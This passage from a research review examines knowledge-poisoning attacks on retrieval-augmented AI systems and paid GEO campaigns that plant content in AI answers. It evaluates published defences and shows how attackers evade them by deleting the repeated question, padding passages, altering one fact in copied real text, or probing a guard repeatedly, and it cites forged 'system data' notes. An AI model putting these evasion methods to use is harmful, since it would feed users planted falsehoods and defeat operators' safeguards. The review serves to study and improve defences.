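On the open web, retrieval also depends on where a text appears. Liu and colleagues published five pairs of closely matched articles, one of each pair on a site that AI search services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any service picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citations within a week. Posting on a well-cited site is not necessarily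 difficult, since 15 of the 22 publishing sites that the researchers tested had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles eleven days after publication, but Doubao and several other services still cited some of them during the remaining four days of the test. A site owner who deletes a false page may have to wait for each search service to update its stored copy, unlike an operator who deletes a passage from their own corpus.

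### The trade in AI answers

Companies already sell this kind of publishing as generative engine optimisation (GEO), which aims to get a client's name or claims into AI answers. Liu and colleagues paid one seller 14 dollars to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes of payment, the seller had published 13 public posts on five sites. An hour later, the chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated invented details that were absent from the AI services' answers before the purchase. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competing information, so we cannot infer from it how often GEO sellers succeed.

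The trade became widely known in China in March 2026, when a national television programme on consumer rights demonstrated one such service. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days the service got leading assistants to rank an invented product above all its competitors. The country's internet regulator then began a campaign against misuse of AI and, in one bulletin, described malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning.

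Tang and colleagues mapped a commercial network to see how large such an operation can be. They bought two articles promoting a fictitious company, then searched for other accounts that shared clients with the accounts that published the articles. They found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms, analysed 1,985 of them, and classified 466,357 articles from those as paid promotion. Most of these labels rest on inference, but a human reviewer agreed with 89 percent of a sample of 153.

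The network's median account on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, had nine followers, so the network depended on search engines and AI assistants to find its articles. A typical title is a question that a buyer might ask, and the article answers it with a list that puts the client first. The title helps with retrieval and the list supplies the answer, which is close to the two-part construction that Zou and colleagues used in the laboratory.

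The researchers then put nine such buyers' questions to nine assistants from China and the United States. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Including copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2 percent. Counting every page that named the client raised it to 20 percent, but some of those pages were genuine coverage.

In a separate 14-question test, the assistants named the client in 52 percent of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68 percent. Some clients are also known independently of the campaign, and Tang and colleagues could not observe what the assistants would have answered without it. Clients that published more articles were no more likely to appear in answers. These results are good evidence that paid articles reach the assistants, but not of how much the articles change the answers. Not all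 of this promotion is false, even if it is undisclosed.

One campaign shows that generators can treat the same claim differently. The network published 1,185 articles naming a client's bicycle brand, many of which placed it at the top of a supposed traditional ranking of makers. Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, repeated the ranking in two of three runs. Gemini also repeated it, drawing on one of the network's articles. Google AI Overviews put an established rival first and attributed the client's claim to the top place to commercial promotion.

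Independent evidence also limited the network's influence. When Tang and colleagues asked whether a stock-advisory client was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned a penalty from its regulator, although the network had published articles defending its clients.

The network's methods changed after the March broadcast, which used ranked lists as its example. On Bilibili, the share of promotional articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50 percent in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026, while more titles contained a buyer's question or an answer to one. The bicycle campaign kept its rankings until early September, then changed within days. Many of the new articles said that rankings or AI answers were misleading and offered to explain the brand's "real" standing. This was a commercial version of the correction used in single-passage attacks. The switch coincided with a new bulletin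 from the regulator, but Tang and colleagues could not tell whether the network was evading detection or its clients had asked for something different.

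## Classifiers that screen passages, and how well they were tested

Most guards detect side effects of how attackers produce planted passages, such as awkward wording or a repeated question, rather than checking whether a passage is true. These guards stop working if attackers remove the side effects, and they also block legitimate passages that share them.

Kumar and Sahaym compared ten defences on the same retrieved passages, counting three settings of their own classifier separately. Seven of the ten were reimplementations. The four corpora held encyclopedia articles, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts, with between 21,000 and 34,000 passages in each. For the encyclopedia corpus, which goes with the Natural Questions set, they planted passages that Zou and colleagues had released, and for the other three they generated passages from published templates. The test was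 small, with 40 evaluation questions per condition and ten retrieved passages per question. In the main attack, five of the ten passages were usually planted, which left about 200 clean passages, so even a measured false-positive rate of zero is compatible with a true rate above 1 percent. The large effects are credible at this scale, but differences of a few points are not.

### Fluency

A language model can estimate how probable each word is, given the words before it. A fluency filter averages the model's surprise over the n words of a passage:

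surprise = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(word i | earlier words)

This quantity is the logarithm of perplexity, though many researchers use "perplexity" for both. The filter blocks a passage whose average is higher than that of nearly all clean passages. Some attackers search for strings of words whose vector matches the question's. These strings are often gibberish, which the filter catches easily. Tables, part numbers and badly scanned pages can be just as improbable under a language model.

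An attacker who asks a language model to write the passage leaves no such trace. Kumar and Sahaym tested a fluency filter based on GPT-2, an early language model, with the threshold set to block about 1 percent of clean passages. It missed all the planted Natural Questions passages, which GPT-4 had written. It missed only 6.2 percent on the medical corpus, where the planted passages came from templates and read less naturally.

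In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to make the signal more sensitive. Their filter, RAGuard, retrieves more passages than the generator needs, splits each one in two and calculates the surprise of each half. It removes a passage if the two values differ by an unusually large amount, or if the higher one is unusually high. The idea is that an attacker's passage often changes in fluency partway through. A third test removes passages that are unusually similar to the question.

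The thresholds come from a sample of the corpus. If each threshold cuts off the most extreme 2.5 percent, the filter could block up to 10 percent of clean passages, because the difference test has a threshold at each end and the other two tests have one each. Kumar and Sahaym measured 9.8 percent on average.

Cheng and colleagues also derive an accuracy guarantee that depends on multiplying the miss rates of the three tests. If each test missed 40 percent of planted passages, only 6.4 percent would pass all three. Multiplying them assumes that the tests fail independently, much as naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently, but a smoothly written passage will tend to pass both fluency tests. If the same 40 percent passed every test, the combined miss rate would still be 40 percent.

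### Overlap with the question

A planted passage has to resemble its target question to be retrieved, so a guard can look for passages that resemble it too closely. RAGuard's third test does this by comparing vectors. FilterRAG, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, measures how densely the question's terms occur in each passage and removes passages that score above a threshold.

The obvious drawback is that good sources also resemble the question. A help page, for example, often uses a customer's question as its heading and answers it underneath. Cheng and colleagues set their threshold using passages drawn at random from the corpus, but almost any passage that a retriever returns is closer to the question than a random one is. Kumar and Sahaym avoided this problem by using clean passages that the retriever had returned.

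For comparison, they also ran a much cruder check that looks for the question word for word and uses shared vocabulary to break ties. On the Natural Questions passages it missed nothing and blocked 2.5 percent of clean text. On the financial corpus it missed 0.9 percent but blocked 29.8 percent of clean text, probably because financial passages share so many words with the questions about them.

### Distance from normal passages

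Other classifiers learn how the vectors of normal passages are distributed and flag outliers. One method, DRS, finds the directions in which clean passages vary least, then flags passages that lie unusually far out along them. Text written to match one question's vector may lie far out in these directions, but a legitimate passage on a subject new to the corpus may too.

In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, DRS missed between 70 and 85 percent of planted passages and blocked between 3.5 and 15.4 percent of clean ones, although its threshold was set to block 1 percent of clean passages. It also needs a lot of clean data. In an earlier version of the experiment, they estimated the normal directions from 199 passages, too few for vectors of 384 numbers, and DRS blocked 94.5 percent of clean medical text. They traced this to their own implementation and corrected it.

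Distance is more useful when each record has a label that can be checked against its content. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that classifies network traffic by retrieving similar past records. The attacker relabels records of real attacks as harmless. The guard compares each record's vector with the average vector of every class, and treats a record labelled harmless as suspicious if it lies closest to a class of attacks. It then moves the record down the ranking, which worked better than deleting it.

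The system fully recovered its normal performance with 1 percent of the records poisoned, and recovered 57 percent with 30 percent poisoned. But its normal performance was poor, well below that of a conventional classifier on the same traffic. The method also has no direct equivalent for prose, because a paragraph that gives the wrong date for a treaty has no separate label to check against its vector.

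### Similarity among the retrieved passages

An attacker who plants five passages for one question usually generates them all with the same prompt, so they resemble each other. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this resemblance in the first stage of its defence. It divides the retrieved passages into two groups by k-means clustering, which assigns each passage's vector to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then measures how similar the passages within a group are, using their vectors and the word sequences they share, and discards a group that is too uniform.

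RAGDefender estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted, ranks the passages by how often they appear in the most similar pairs, and removes the estimated number from the top of the ranking. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) clusters the corpus and removes passages that lie too close to the centre of their cluster.

Honest sources can also be alike, as when ten newspapers print the same agency report. *GuardRAG* acknowledges that its clustering filter may remove honest passages that agree closely. Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's first stage blocked 1.4 percent of clean medical passages but 66.5 percent of clean financial ones. A likely reason is that financial reports use standard wording.

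These filters have little evidence to use when the attacker plants a single passage. Zhou and colleagues deliberately let a lone planted passage through the first stage to avoid discarding the clean passages grouped with it. A second stage, in which the language model compares the passages with its own knowledge, is meant to catch it. With the model Mistral-Nemo, one planted PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 68 percent of HotpotQA questions without a defence and 54 percent with the first stage alone. The rate fell from 51 to 40 percent on Natural Questions and rose from 43 to 44 percent on MS MARCO. Since many recent attacks need only one passage, a guard that relies on similarity between passages covers only part of the threat.

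### Attention and learned combinations

A language model generating text gives different weights, called attention, to different parts of its input. AVFilter adds up the attention that each retrieved passage receives. If the totals vary too much between passages, AVFilter removes the passage with the highest total and checks again. A passage written to determine the answer should receive unusual attention, but so should a legitimate passage if it is the only one containing the answer. According to Kumar and Sahaym, AVFilter's developers reported false-positive rates from 5 to 45 percent.

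A detector can also seem to work because of attention when a much simpler feature would separate the test passages. The test data for D-SCAN, another attention-based detector, contained planted passages of 119 to 162 words and clean passages of exactly 100 words. Kumar and Sahaym calculated that counting words would give an AUROC of 0.999 on that data.

A developer can train a classifier on labelled passages to combine several signals. Kumar and Sahaym trained a small neural network on overlap with the question, length, vectors, vocabulary and comparisons between the retrieved passages. On the medical corpus, it caught every planted passage and flagged no clean ones. A filter that only counted words did equally well, because most of the planted passages had between 37 and 50 words and the clean abstracts were longer. A classifier that learns this difference will treat any short clean passage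 as suspect.

*RAGuard* (2026), a defence unrelated to Cheng and colleagues' filter of the same name, combines a retrieval check with one during generation. The paper argues that filters based on labelled examples or fixed rules fail against new styles of attack. Its own system has not yet been tested on PoisonedRAG.

### Deleting the repeated question

PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, which makes the passages easier to detect when that code is used to test a guard. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used passages containing the question. In five others, the planted passages stood out by their length or repeated text. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-positive rate at the operating point, so readers cannot tell how much honest text those defences blocked.

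They then deleted the question from the start of the Natural Questions passages and changed nothing else. Each cell gives the miss rate followed by the false-positive rate, in percent:

| Guard | Question included | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (GPT-2) | 100 / 0.5 | 100 / 0.5 |
| RAGuard | 19.1 / 6.5 | 76.3 / 6.1 |
| DRS | 85.4 / 15.4 | 93.0 / 16.4 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0 / 14.9 | 7.0 / 15.3 |
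| RAGDefender | 4.5 / 2.5 | 17.2 / 11.7 |
| Kumar and Sahaym's classifier | 1.5 / 1.0 | 11.8 / 1.4 |
| Search for the exact question | 0.0 / 2.5 | 88.2 / 2.3 |

RAGuard degraded the most of the published filters. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so it lost much of its ability to rank planted passages above clean ones, and a new threshold would not have fixed this. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it would have missed 79.6 percent of planted passages. The classifier that Kumar and Sahaym trained did much better, but they attribute this largely to passage length, since the planted passages were still short for that corpus.

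TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less because the five passages for each question still resembled each other. To check their reimplementations, Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code of both filters on the five passages with the highest retrieval scores. With the question included, an average of 4.79 of those five were planted. TrustRAG removed 99 percent of the planted passages, but for 84 of 100 questions it left the generator with no passages at all. An attacker who only wanted to keep the system from using its sources would have succeeded on those questions.

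With the question deleted, an average of only 2.40 of the top five passages were planted. TrustRAG removed 85 percent of these, leaving 0.36 per question, while RAGDefender removed about 60 percent, leaving 0.97. The remaining planted passages matter because Zou and colleagues found that one planted passage among five could produce the attacker's chosen answer about half the time.

Deleting the question raised the learned classifier's miss rate by 42 percentage points on the financial corpus but by less than one on the medical corpus, where length was enough to identify the planted passages. Padding those passages to a normal length raised it by 98 points on the medical corpus but by only 1.4 on the financial corpus. A researcher who tried only one of these changes on one corpus could easily conclude that the classifier was robust.

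### Padding an average instead of a sum

Padding a passage resembles a good-word attack, but a fluency filter averages surprise over the whole passage, so padding lowers the score only if it is less surprising than the original text. Suppose a planted passage of 40 words has an average surprise of 5 and the guard blocks anything above 4. If the attacker adds 60 words of ordinary prose with an average surprise of 3, the new average is (40 × 5 + 60 × 3) / 100 = 3.8, and the passage gets through. If the attacker shuffles those 60 words and their average rises to 8, the passage scores 6.8, which is worse than the original 5.

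A good word attack on a classifier that sums scores needs words with negative weights, because neutral words leave the sum unchanged however many the spammer adds. If the classifier averages scores instead, any text that scores below the threshold will work if there is enough of it, so an attacker can copy ordinary paragraphs without searching for good words. However, the filler can't bring the average below its own, whereas adding more good words can keep lowering a sum.

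Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted medical passages to the length of normal ones, first with sentences from clean passages and then with the same sentences after shuffling their words. The cells again give the miss rate and the false-positive rate in percent:

| Guard | No padding | Ordinary sentences | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (GPT-2) | 6.2 / 0.0 | 36.1 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| RAGuard | 0.0 / 11.5 | 51.9 / 10.3 | 0.0 / 11.0 |
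| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0 / 1.4 | 78.1 / 1.7 | 82.7 / 1.3 |
| RAGDefender | 0.0 / 5.5 | 40.5 / 59.9 | 15.1 / 36.4 |
| Kumar and Sahaym's classifier | 0.0 / 0.0 | 98.5 / 0.0 | 98.6 / 0.0 |

Shuffled words failed completely against the two filters that measure fluency, much as random words had failed against spam filters, but for a different reason. Earlier spam had already made unusual words suspicious, so random words hurt spammers. Shuffled words fail here because a language model scores each word based on the words before it. A naive Bayes filter ignores word order, so a shuffled paragraph of good words would mislead it just as well as the original paragraph.

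Both kinds of padding worked against TrustRAG and the learned classifier. The classifier had learned to associate short passages with poison. Against TrustRAG, the added text probably worked by making the five planted passages less alike. Padding with ordinary sentences also made RAGDefender remove 59.9 percent of the clean passages, so the attack did harm even when the filter caught the poison.

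These results suggest running a fluency filter together with a filter that compares passages, since shuffled words get past only the comparison filter. An attacker would then use ordinary sentences, which make both filters less effective. Kumar and Sahaym did not report how many passages would get past both filters together.

### Edits that cost retrieval

A spammer chooses the recipient, so adding words to a message does not affect where it goes. A planted passage, however, must outrank other passages to be retrieved, and every edit changes its vector, which can change its rank. Kumar and Sahaym therefore counted an evasion as successful only if the retriever still returned the edited passage for its target question, the false claim remained intact, and the guard let the passage through. Retrieval survival is the share of planted passages that the retriever still returned for their target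 questions after editing.

Deleting the repeated question lowered survival only from 99 to 93 percent, but that test used a corpus of 24,295 passages. Planted passages face much more competition in a larger corpus. When Zou and colleagues planted the false statements without the question in the full corpus of 2.7 million passages, the retriever returned only 48 percent of them, though it was choosing five passages instead of ten. RAGuard's miss rate of 76.3 percent therefore overstates how many planted passages would reach the generator in a corpus of that size.

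Evading the classifier reduced retrieval most on medical text. Deleting the question and matching the length to normal passages got every planted passage past the learned classifier, but the retriever returned only 18 percent of them. After the same edits, it returned 69 percent on the financial corpus and 50 percent on the legal one. Padding alone reduced retrieval much less. With the question still in place, the retriever returned 84 percent of medical passages padded with ordinary sentences and 96 percent of those padded with shuffled words.

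An attacker can avoid most of this cost by starting from a real passage on the subject and changing only the relevant fact. Kumar and Sahaym did this and also matched the length:

| Corpus | Retrieval survival | Learned classifier's miss rate | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 95.8% | 100% | about 96% |
| Natural Questions | 86.2% | 94.8% | about 82% |
| Legal | 75.7% | 49.7% | about 38% |

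The copied text comes from a clean passage relevant to the question, so it helps with retrieval and has the vocabulary and style of clean text. Some spammers had used a similar trick, quoting a victim's own mailing-list post above an advertisement. The attack did less well on the legal corpus, where Kumar and Sahaym had cut the contracts into passages of exactly 150 words, which made padded passages harder to retrieve.

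Kumar and Sahaym also simulated an attacker who tests passages against the guard, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did. Starting from an imitation of a real passage, the attacker replaced words one at a time and learned after each try only whether the guard had let the passage through. Within 500 tries, 97.7 percent of the passages got past the learned classifier. Kumar and Sahaym did not tune this attack to any other guard, so a determined attacker could do at least as well against the others as this one did.

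### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Padding with shuffled words made the learned classifier's threshold useless but left most of its ranking intact. This happened because the original test was so easy. When every planted passage is short and begins with the question, the classifier scores nearly all of them close to 1 and nearly all clean passages close to 0. Any threshold in between makes the same decisions, so the developer cannot tell from the test whether the chosen threshold is a good one. In 12 of 26 conditions, three rules for setting the threshold gave identical decisions on every passage.

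Padding removes one of the two clues, because the planted passages' length now looks safe while their overlap with the question still looks suspicious. Their scores therefore fall far below the threshold but mostly stay above those of clean passages. To test this explanation, Kumar and Sahaym retrained the network without passage length as an input. Its miss rate on passages padded with shuffled words fell from 98.8 to 2.6 percent, and its ranking improved too. A classifier built from decision trees and given all the original inputs missed none of the padded passages. Padding therefore does not defeat every learned classifier, and this network was particularly fragile.

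An operator who notices the problem can lower the threshold. Setting it from the scores of clean passages reduced the miss rate on padded medical text from 98.3 to 75.0 percent and blocked about 1.5 percentage points more clean text. But when the planted passages had neither the repeated question nor an unusual length, the network's AUROC was 0.48 and the decision trees' was 0.57, about as good as guessing. The same change then lowered the miss rate by only 2.9 percentage points. Resetting the threshold helps only if the passages still contain some clue the classifier can use, and an operator needs both the AUROC and the error rates to distinguish a badly set threshold from a lack of clues.

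### Filters against a claim split between two passages

Guards that examine one passage at a time have an additional problem with the attack of Zhang and colleagues, which divides a false claim between two passages so that neither states it. They tested five filters, with two planted passages among the ten retrieved and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator. Besides AVFilter, FilterRAG and RAGDefender, they used RAGForensics, in which a language model judges whether each passage is likely to cause a wrong answer, and MIS, which keeps the largest set of passages that do not contradict each other. The table gives the attack success rate:

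| Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| AVFilter | 72.3% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| MIS | 56.5% | 78.6% | 76.0% |
| RAGForensics | 48.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| FilterRAG | 40.6% | 15.3% | 57.0% |
| RAGDefender | 28.9% | 24.4% | 42.3% |

Every filter reduced the attack's success, but none stopped it. The older PoisonedRAG attack, also limited to two passages, succeeded on 32.3 percent of Natural Questions without a filter and on 1.0 percent with RAGDefender. RAGDefender was also the best filter against the split claim on two of the three question sets. Both planted passages repeat the question and end with its keywords, which probably makes them similar enough for RAGDefender to detect.

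Zhang and colleagues gave no false-positive rates for the filters, so it is unclear whether a stricter threshold would have stopped the attack without blocking too many legitimate passages. Their attacker also had an advantage, because if AVFilter blocked a passage, the attacker could try up to ten other combinations of endings and observe the system's answers.

The passages are easier to spot than the results suggest. The published examples repeat the question and end with bracketed notes made to look like system data, including an instruction to treat the statement as "the canonical database fact". Without such endings, the attack succeeded on only 42 percent of Natural Questions, even with no filter in place. A guard could look for these notes, but none of the five filters was built to do so. Zhang and colleagues expected defenders to block fixed phrases, so they gave each note a random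 identifier and time, and generated up to 500 alternative wordings for each of the two types of ending.

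## Whether retraining keeps up when the guard protects a corpus

An operator whose guard misses reworded passages can retrain it on them, as Lowd and Meek did with padded spam. Three circumstances favoured retraining for mail. Recipients saw the spam that got through and could report it with one click. Spammers sent much the same pitch to many people, so early reports helped a filter block later copies. A filter could also update its word counts quickly, while a spammer needed thousands of test messages to find new good words. These explanations are plausible but largely unmeasured. Lowd and Meek only assumed that retraining was the faster process, and they gave their filter correct labels for all the padded spam.

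### From a false answer to a labelled passage

The user of a RAG system sees an answer but not the passage behind it. People usually ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they have no reason to complain about a plausible false date, whereas they easily recognize an unwanted advertisement. Even a user who later discovers the mistake may blame the language model, which also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

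If someone reports a false answer, the operator still has to find the passage that caused it. Tran and colleagues call this traceback and treat it as a separate stage of defence. The operator needs a record of what the retriever returned for that answer, and a reviewer must decide whether the suspect passage is planted, honestly mistaken or out of date. If the attacker has split the false claim between two passages, a reviewer who reads them separately may clear both.

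Each label is also less useful than it would be in spam filtering. An attack may consist of five passages about one question. Deleting them ends the attack, and a classifier trained on their words learns mostly about the subject of that question, so it may start to flag honest passages on the same subject. The labels help against the next attack only if the attacker leaves the same traces, such as a repeated question or an unusual length. Commercial promotion is more like spam. The network that Tang and colleagues mapped published hundreds of thousands of articles that followed similar plans, so examples of some could help a guard find others, at least until the network changed its titles.

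Retraining takes little computing time. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) reports about 20 seconds per pass through the data for a detector trained on 1,000 examples. The delay comes from collecting the examples, because the operator has to wait for somebody to notice a false answer. In the meantime, an attacker can have a language model reword five passages in minutes.

### How rarity affects the supply of labels

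An operator could try to avoid waiting for complaints by reviewing whatever the guard flags. Whether this works depends on how common poison is. Take a guard that catches 90 percent of bad items and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones, and let it judge a million items:

| | Half the items are bad | 50 items are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items flagged | 450,000 | 45 |
| Good items flagged | 5,000 | about 10,000 |
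| Share of flags that are right | 98.9% | 0.45% |

The first column resembles a mail filter and the second a large corpus with ten attacks of five passages each. The guard is equally accurate in both. In general,

share of flags that are right = p × c / [ p × c + (1 − p) × f ]

where p is the share of items that are bad, c the share of bad items caught and f the false-positive rate.

A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag in the corpus would need about 335 hours to find 45 poisoned passages. If the operator skipped the review and retrained the guard on all the flags, more than 99 percent of the passages labeled as poison would be clean. The five poisoned passages that the guard missed would be labeled clean, even though they are the most important examples for it to learn from. For even half of its flags to be correct, the guard's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0045 percent.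 Tests with a few hundred clean passages are too small to show whether any guard achieves that rate.

Planted passages make up a much larger share of what a guard screens when it screens only the passages retrieved for a targeted question. In the experiments of Kumar and Sahaym, they made up between 1.5 and 2.3 percent of each corpus but between 9 and 75 percent of the passages retrieved. If five of ten retrieved passages are planted, 98.9 percent of the imaginary guard's flags are again correct. If only one is planted, the figure is 90.9 percent.

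But the operator doesn't know which questions are targets. Suppose one question in 10,000 is a target and the retriever returns ten passages per question. Of the 100,000 passages retrieved for 10,000 questions, five are planted. This is the same proportion as 50 in a million, so 0.45 percent of the guard's flags are again correct. Reviewing the flags takes less work than this suggests, because popular passages come up repeatedly and need only one review. The operator can also start with answers that users have questioned, or with subjects that somebody has a motive to falsify. This raises the share of correct flags but finds only the attacks that the operator thought to look for.

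A guard's score also overstates the risk when planted passages are rarer than in the data used to calibrate it. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their classifier on sets in which 34.3 percent of passages were planted. If it gives a passage a 90 percent probability of being planted, the same evidence implies a probability below 0.1 percent in a corpus with only 50 planted passages per million. An operator can adjust the scores for a different share of planted passages, but when Kumar and Sahaym tried this on three corpora, the total loss from errors stayed the same on two and rose on the third.

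### Training on home-made poison

Researchers avoid the shortage of labeled examples by writing as much poison as they want themselves. A guard trained on these examples may learn only the style of whoever wrote them, so researchers need to test it on a kind of poison it wasn't trained on.

Tan and colleagues' detector checks answers rather than passages. It compares the generator's activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes a question and the retrieved text) with labelled examples of correct and poisoned answers. It caught at least 96 percent of poisoned answers in every reported test. It usually flagged 1 or 2 percent of correct answers, but up to 7.5 percent with one combination of model and retriever.

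They tried three methods of producing poison, and the detector did well on all of them. They do not report training it on two methods and testing it on the third, and they propose building new training data for new attacks. Their two classes also leave out honest mistakes. A detector that has learned to distinguish correct answers from the attacker's answers might flag any wrong answer. That would help users but send the operator looking for poison that isn't there. A text classifier they ran for comparison caught 97.7 percent of the poison on Natural Questions, with 6.3 percent false positives, so these attacks may have been fairly easy to recognise from their wording alone.

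*RAGuard*, the July 2026 paper and not Cheng and colleagues' filter, tested whether training could teach a retriever to rank poison lower. The researchers had a language model rewrite correct passages in three ways: by adding invented facts, by reversing key facts and by inserting faulty reasoning. They then trained the retriever to minimise

loss = max( 0, s(question, bad passage) − s(question, correct passage) + 0.2 )

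where s is the similarity of two vectors. The loss is zero once the correct passage is more similar to the question than the bad one by at least 0.2. For clean training examples, a random passage took the place of the bad one.

The table compares this retriever with one trained only on clean examples. It gives the number of questions for which a poisoned passage outranked the correct one and misled the generator, calculated from the published percentages, out of those for which the retriever returned any poison:

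| Poisoning level | Trained on clean text | Trained on poison |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 of 33 | 3 of 33 |
| 10% | 7 of 69 | 5 of 69 |
| 20% | 4 of 139 | 9 of 139 |
| 30% | 10 of 190 | 13 of 190 |

Training on poison helped at only one of the four levels, and only that level supports the paper's summary that such training reduces attack success without eliminating it. The counts are too small, and come from too few runs, to show that the training did harm, but they give no reason to think it helped. The test was also easy, because the retriever had trained on the same three kinds of poison. The retriever found correct passages more often than before, but the paper warns that it may have partly memorised the passages that answer its training questions. On a medical corpus, where both retrievers rarely found the correct passage, the attack succeeded on 0.8 percent of questions with the ordinary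 retriever and 0.7 percent with the one trained on poison.

The same researchers trained a text classifier to tell the rewritten passages from the originals. On Natural Questions it caught only about 23 percent of the rewritten passages, and its published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the originals. Even with labels for every example, the two kinds of passage were too similar for it to separate reliably. Their other filter needs no labels. It leaves out each retrieved passage in turn and measures how the answer changes. No attack succeeded against it at the two poisoning levels they tested, but they expect it to fail when two planted passages make the same false claim, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged.

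Kumar and Sahaym come closer to testing a learned classifier on unfamiliar poison. For the Natural Questions test, they trained it only on passages planted for two other question sets. It did well on new passages built the same way, and fairly well when they deleted the question. But it missed nearly all the length-matched copies of real passages with one altered fact, and its AUROC on them was 0.518, little better than guessing. Retraining it on the altered passages could help only if they shared some other feature that honest passages lacked.

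### Tests in which both sides adapt

Testing whether retraining keeps up requires repeated rounds in which the defender learns from new poison and the attacker responds. In the mail experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, such a game never reached a stable outcome. There seems to be no published test that repeatedly retrains a guard classifier on the poisoned passages it missed while an attacker adapts to each new version. Three studies from late 2026 examine related contests.

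In the closest study, *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked search agents, which are language models that search in several steps before answering. Their attacker kept a list of up to ten strategies for forging documents and revised it after comparing successful attempts with failures. The agent's standing instructions then included a description of the current strategies. This defence was a written warning rather than a retrained classifier, but it gave the agent more information about the attack than a real operator would normally have.

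They ran three rounds with five models and three sets of questions. An attack succeeded if the agent accepted a forged document as evidence, or if the contradiction between forged and real documents made it refuse to answer. The table shows the average success rate, with the part due to accepted forgeries in brackets:

| Round | After the attacker's update | After the defender's update |
|---|---|---|
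| 1 | 74.6% (26.7%) | 61.8% (17.3%) |
| 2 | 64.2% (15.7%) | 60.5% (15.5%) |
| 3 | 65.2% (16.1%) | 64.9% (17.3%) |

The first warning reduced the overall success rate by 12.8 percentage points, the second by 3.7 and the third by only 0.3. An attacker who wanted one particular false answer did much worse than the overall rate indicates. Acceptance of forged documents fell by about a third after the first warning and never returned to its original level. Most of the remaining successes were refusals, which help an attacker who wants to suppress an answer but not one who wants to replace it.

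The averages also hide large differences between models. For GLM-5.1, the first warning cut the total from 79 to 33 percent, and the total was 35 percent after the last warning. For Qwen3-Max, the total fell only from 86 to 81 percent over the whole contest. How much a defender gains from learning about an attack may therefore depend heavily on the model using the information.

*FORK* (2026) studies a guardrail that controls what a model discloses to people trying to extract information from it. The guardrail and the attacker took turns updating, four times each. The guardrail's first two updates reduced the attacker's average success rate across all its versions from 51.0 to 32.7 percent. Each later version of the attacker then regained between 1.6 and 4.7 percentage points against the guardrail it faced. These figures come from the examples used in training, so they describe how the contest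 developed, not how well the guardrail would do on new cases.

*CoDeL* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for retraining. It concerns instructions to an AI agent planted in text, such as a command on a web page to send data somewhere. The attack success rate fell from 29.4 to 3.2 percent over ten rounds in which both sides adapted, but rose from 27.3 to 66.2 percent when the defender could not learn. A defence that keeps learning can therefore overtake an attacker who also keeps learning, at least when the attack consists of instructions that don't belong in the text, which stand out in a way that false statements of fact do not.

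All three contests give the defender information that the operator of a corpus has trouble getting. *CoDeL*'s defender received a fresh set of vulnerabilities every round, and Wang and colleagues told their defender exactly what the attacker was doing. The contests are evidence about how fast a defender can improve once it knows of an attack, but they cannot show whether it would find out in time.

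### Attacks on reports and reputations

User reports might ease the shortage of labels, but the guard can also learn from false reports. A company could report a competitor's product pages as poisoned, and a reviewer with 10,000 reports to get through might accept them without much checking. After retraining, the guard would block the competitor's honest pages, and the generator would answer without them. This parallels the focused attack, in which a contractor's spam trained a mail filter to block a rival's bid.

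The operator can test the guard on the competitor's pages because many are already in the corpus, whereas the mail user could not test the filter on a bid that had not arrived. An operator who tests each retrained guard on known good pages from every source would notice if it had begun to reject the competitor's. This test is less useful for a source that has published little so far.

Retraining also exposes safety classifiers, which screen requests to language models, to poisoning. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that when a classifier was retrained on attacks it had caught, poisoning about 1 percent of the retraining data made it misclassify nearly all inputs of chosen kinds.

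An operator can also use reviews to judge sources instead of retraining the classifier on text. Kumar and Sahaym's system keeps a record for each source, adding a bad mark when a reviewer finds one of its passages poisoned and a good mark when the passage is clean. The share of bad marks, compared with the share of poison that the system expects overall, gives a multiplier κ. The guard then blocks a passage if its estimated probability of being poisoned is at least

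1 / (1 + ρ × κ)

where ρ is the cost of missing a poisoned passage divided by the cost of blocking a clean one. If ρ is 10, the threshold for an average source, with κ = 1, is 9.1 percent. For a source with the worst reputation the system allows, κ = 20, it is 0.5 percent, so almost any suspicion is enough to block the passage.

Old marks gradually lose weight, and good marks lose it four times as fast as bad ones. With each new review of the source, a good mark keeps 98 percent of its weight and a bad mark 99.5 percent. This makes it harder for an attacker to publish honest text for a while and live off the reputation. In the long run, if a fraction e of a source's marks are bad, their weighted share is

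4e / (1 + 3e)

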